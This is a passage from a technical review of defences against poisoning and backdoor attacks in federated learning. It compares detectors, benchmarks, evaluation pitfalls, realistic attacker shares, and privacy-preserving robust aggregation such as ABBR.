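|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (2020) | Yes, before training | No | No (tested up to 50% malicious) | Trained network | Sample of parameters | Not tested |
| Classifier trained on simulated attacks | 5% of the data | No | No | Trained network | One layer, update length | Mostly held |
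| Auditor | Public dataset | No | No | Trained auditor | Whole model | Not tested |
| FLAD | 200–300 images | No | No | Choice of layers | A few layers | Held against a weak attack |
| FLTrust | 100 examples | No | No | None | Whole update | Held at first, later beaten |
| SafeFL | No | No | Yes | Artificial examples | Whole model | Held, perhaps with the examples still secret |
| MESAS | No | No | Yes | None | Whole model | Held |
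| FedGraph | No | No | Yes | None | Whole update | Not tested |
| FLDetector | No | Yes | Unproven without one | None | Whole update | Failed |
| FLANDERS | No | Yes | Only at the start | Choice of parameters | 500 parameters | Failed once the choice was known |
| AdaAggRL | Possibly, for its reward | Yes | No, in tests with two attacks | Trained policy | Whole update | Held against an attack trained on an earlier version |
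| FedMAST | No, but 50 clean rounds | Yes | Unproven without one | Stored history | Whole update | Held with the history secret |
| HMP-GAE | No | Yes | Unproven without one | Trained network | Whole update | Not tested |
| FedLNS | No | Yes | Yes | None | Normalisation layers | Not tested |
| SENTINEL | No, but 1,000 clean steps | Yes | Yes, at every stage | None | Signals between layers | Held against a strong, visible attack |

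If a server cannot recognise returning clients, as is the case with most phone apps, it can use only the first eight detectors. Five of these need data similar to the clients' own, and the other three assume that most clients are honest.

A trained detector still has all of these needs, and it gives attackers something new to copy. Most of the successes in the last column come from tests that the detector's designers ran. Outsiders designed the attack that defeated FLDetector and the later one that got past FLTrust.

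### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six recurring weaknesses in how researchers test them. They then measured how each weakness affects the results, mostly using the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious.

| Pitfall | How common it is | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% rely on MNIST | An attack costs the trimmed mean at most 2 points on MNIST and up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
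| Clients with similar data | About 50% use identically distributed data | Accuracy under attack falls from 80% to 59% as clients' data become more uneven |
| Slow training algorithms | About 40% have clients send a single gradient per round | An attack on MNIST costs 15 points, against 2 with local training |
| Small systems | Only 24% test phone-scale training | Plain averaging survives when attackers are a few per cent of a huge population |
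| Simple attacks | About 40% | A stronger attack lowers accuracy to 51%, against 59% for an older one |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% report results client by client | A model with 48% overall accuracy averages 27% across classes |

Easy data, similar clients and simple attacks make the defence look stronger than it is, while a slow algorithm makes it look weaker because the attacker gets 2,000 rounds to do damage instead of 50. Correcting only one of these weaknesses could therefore make a paper's conclusions less accurate.

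When class sizes are unequal, overall accuracy can hide the damage an attack does. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the training images from every class except one. The attack reduced accuracy, averaged over the classes, from 52% to 27%. Yet overall accuracy under attack was 48%, compared with 43% on the full dataset, which made the trimmed mean seem more robust with less data. The common class accounted for much of the 48%.

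Khan and colleagues also tested FedRecover, which rebuilds a model after a detector has identified the attackers. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below the model trained without an attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, it finished 11 and 19 points below the models trained without an attack. Those tests assumed perfect detection. When the detector missed 30% of attackers and flagged 30% of honest clients, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy on a task where the model trained without an attack reached 82%.

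FedRecover may not be worth using even when detection is perfect. In one comparison it reached about 76%, while retraining from scratch with the honest clients reached about 80% for the same amount of communication. With local training, both methods fully restored the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models.

The survey supports its criticisms with experiments on only three defences, none of which is a learned detector. Still, FLDetector's failure against an informed attacker shows how much the choice of attack can matter.

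### A benchmark with 2,040 settings

Zhang and colleagues avoided several of these problems by running 15 attacks and 17 defences in one code base. They tested each combination on two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, which makes 2,040 settings. For uneven data they used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

The table shows averages over the two algorithms and both ways of dividing the data. The accuracy columns cover attacks that alter updates directly. The backdoor columns also include targeted label flipping, which needs no trigger. DnC is one of the rules that Gabrielli and colleagues paired with FLANDERS.

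| Defence | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST backdoor success | CIFAR-10 backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% | 9% |
| MultiKrum | 57% | 65% | 33% | 9% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 55% |
| DnC | 83% | 70% | 53% | 18% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |

No defence did best in every column. FLTrust kept the highest accuracy on both datasets, but nearly half of the backdoors got past it on CIFAR-10. MultiKrum stopped those backdoors but did worse than plain averaging against the other attacks on MNIST. FLAME was never the best but had no very bad result, perhaps because it combines clustering with a limit on update length.

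FLTrust had an advantage here, since the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients'. On MNIST, its accuracy fell by about one point as the malicious share rose from 10% to 48%, while Krum's fell by about 35. But the benchmark's attacks were not tailored to each defence. Its version of the Fang attack, for instance, is always designed to get past Krum. The results therefore show how well the defences withstand a range of known attacks, and an attacker who knew which defence was in use could do more damage.

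One finding seems to contradict Khan and colleagues. They treat random noise and reversed signs as naive attacks, yet Zhang and colleagues found these among the most damaging on average. The averages include defences that crude attacks ruin completely, and some subtle attacks were badly tuned. A Little Is Enough shifts each parameter by $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ is the largest value that satisfies

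$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20 clients and four attackers, the right side is 9/16, so $z$ is only about 0.16. On CIFAR-10 the attack lowered average accuracy by one point, from 71% to 70%. Surviving such a small shift is weak evidence of robustness, and a real attacker could simply try a larger $z$.

The defences also differed in running time. On a small MNIST model, robust statistics such as Krum and the median took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long, and DeepSight, which runs each client's model on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long. Plain averaging is so fast that even a defence many times slower may be practical, but one that is a million times slower is a problem for a server that trains for thousands of rounds.

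The benchmark tests 17 defences, but none is an autoencoder, a trained classifier or a learned aggregation policy, so it cannot show whether learned detectors beat simpler ones.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Krum's accuracy depended more on the experimental setup than on whether it was attacked. In the AdaAggRL experiments, Krum kept between 70% and 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks, while in the FedReason experiments it reached 53% on the same dataset with no attack. The two sets of experiments used different models and numbers of clients, and divided the data differently.

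Even the direction of an effect can differ between studies. Allouah and colleagues found that bucketing raised Krum's worst result on MNIST from 10% to 36%, but in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Krum averaged 58% on MNIST without bucketing and 39% with it.

The papers also report different metrics. An AUC of 0.96 is not equivalent to an F1 score of 0.96 or a detection accuracy of 96%, and only the last two depend on a chosen threshold. In some experiments, the detector is given the number of malicious clients, which a real server would not know. Others report the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which hides any later collapse. A few tables, including SafeFL's, contradict the described method.

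Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers, but researchers often test against old defenses. *GShield*, from December 2025, compares its method with FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which date from 2017 to 2022. Beating all four doesn't show whether it would beat another detector from 2025.

González and colleagues built ByzFL, a shared library of attacks and aggregation rules, because most published results come from custom code with its own assumptions. ByzFL scores a defence by its worst result over a set of attacks, since an attacker can choose the most damaging one. For example, a defence that kept 85%, 84% and 41% accuracy under three attacks would score 41%. One that kept 68%, 66% and 64% would score 64%, despite its lower average (66% against 70%).

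Scoring a defence by its worst result across attacks is right when the attacker can choose the attack, but scores from different sets of attacks still aren't comparable. Adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it, so a more thorough evaluation can make a defence look worse. ByzFL also uses the best accuracy reached during training for each attack.

### Whether real systems face so many attackers

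Most of these experiments make 10% to 40% of clients malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is unrealistic for phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of clients would control 250 million phones. Buying that many cheap phones, at their estimate of $25 each, would cost over $6 billion. An attacker who broke into other people's phones instead would have to avoid malware scanners and keep the attack code up to date with the app. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

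They propose limits of 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for those who alter updates. At the 0.01% limit, a server that picks 50 clients at random would select an attacker in about one round in 200. With plain averaging, altered updates lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a drop of ten points in its introduction but about two in its results.

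Shejwalkar and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in production. They say that a single selected attacker can ruin a plainly averaged model with one enormous update. But they score each run by its highest accuracy at any point, so a model can score well because it was accurate before the first attacker was selected. They also treat a nine-point loss as robustness, which is hard to reconcile with their argument elsewhere in the paper that a loss of a few points is commercially significant.

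The case for simple defences is stronger. With up to 1% of clients malicious, norm bounding, which only limits the length of each update, kept the loss of accuracy below one point in most settings, as did MultiKrum and the trimmed mean. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of clients, while MultiKrum's grows with the square of that number. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two. Limiting how much data each client can contribute also stopped most data poisoning.

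Later work supports part of this argument. Khan and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, trained a language model on the Stack Overflow data. An attack by 20% of users seriously damaged the model, but plain averaging was unaffected when attackers were rare. They put the limit at 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. Zhang and colleagues object that tests with so few attackers leave larger groups of attackers unexamined.

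*BadSampler* (2024) describes a poisoning attack designed for the stricter limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, on both the number of clients and the share that are malicious. *XFED* describes an attack that is easier to run because the attackers do not need to communicate, see other clients' updates or know the defence, although breaking into phones remains just as hard. It got past eight defences on six datasets.

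The argument is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only untargeted attacks, so it leaves out backdoors, which can do harm without lowering accuracy. It assumes that the operator can prevent fake accounts, which is difficult when anyone may join, as in Gauntlet. It also relies on a large number of clients, since one compromised hospital in a group of 20 is already 5% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that institutions sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, so a lasting break-in is unlikely, but their experiments do not test that claim.

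### When the server cannot see the updates

Researchers can reconstruct private data from an update, and AdaAggRL does this roughly when it estimates a client's images. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the original protocol, in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

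Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the mask 10, A and C share −7, and B and C share 2. A sends 3 + 10 − 7 = 6, B sends 5 − 10 + 2 = −3, and C sends 4 + 7 − 2 = 9. The sum is 12, as it would be without masks, but no single message reveals an update. The masks also hide the source of an attack. If C's update were 1,000, the server would get a strange total of 1,008 but couldn't tell which client caused it.

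All 15 detectors in the table, as well as Krum and the median, need information that this protocol hides. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* mentions two attempts to detect malicious updates while preserving privacy. PEAR computes similarities on encrypted updates, and FedGT borrows from group testing, which looks for culprits by testing groups instead of individuals.

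*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes ABBR, a system in which each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each of two servers. An update of 3 might become 8 and −5. The servers can add and subtract hidden values on their own, but they must exchange messages to multiply two hidden values. Comparing two updates of 11 million parameters takes about 11 million such multiplications.

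ABBR shortens the updates first. Both servers generate the same random matrix of +1s and −1s and use it to reduce each update to $k$ numbers, which requires only addition and subtraction. The length must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{4+2\eta}{\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3}\,\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of clients, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in squared distances and $\eta$ controls how often a distance may exceed it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\eta=1$ and 32 clients, ABBR uses 2,332 numbers per update. The servers then run a filter such as MultiKrum or FLAME on the short versions and average the full versions of the updates that pass. Before averaging, they shrink any accepted update of more than median length to the length of the shortest one.

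These are the costs of one round with 32 clients and an 11-million-parameter image classifier:

| Private filter | Time | Data exchanged between servers |
|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum, full-length updates | 4.1 hours | 16,141 GB |
| MultiKrum with ABBR | 2.2 minutes | 3.7 GB |
| FLAME, full-length updates | 4.1 hours | 17,217 GB |
| FLAME with ABBR | 2.2 minutes | 3.7 GB |

With 128 clients, FLAME with ABBR takes 16 minutes and 78 GB per round, so a run of 1,000 rounds would need 11 days for filtering alone. Without attackers, the shorter updates also lowered FLAME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.9% to 75.4%, and roughly doubling $k$ raised it to 76.9%.

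In the attack experiments, ABBR's filters generally protected the model about as well as the original filters. The experiments ran without the encryption, which should not affect the filters' decisions. Two of the attackers tested knew the filter and every honest update, but neither exploited the random matrix. An attacker who learned the matrix could make changes that leave all 2,332 numbers the same, as is also possible with FLAD's three numbers.

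ABBR cannot run the median or the trimmed mean, which compare individual parameters. It protects privacy only if the two servers do not collude, since together they could reconstruct every update. The ABBR paper does not test a learned detector. One that reads a few thousand values, as the 2020 autoencoder does, might be practical, because the servers can pick out those values without exchanging messages. They would still have to run the network on hidden numbers, and nobody has measured how much computation and communication that would take.
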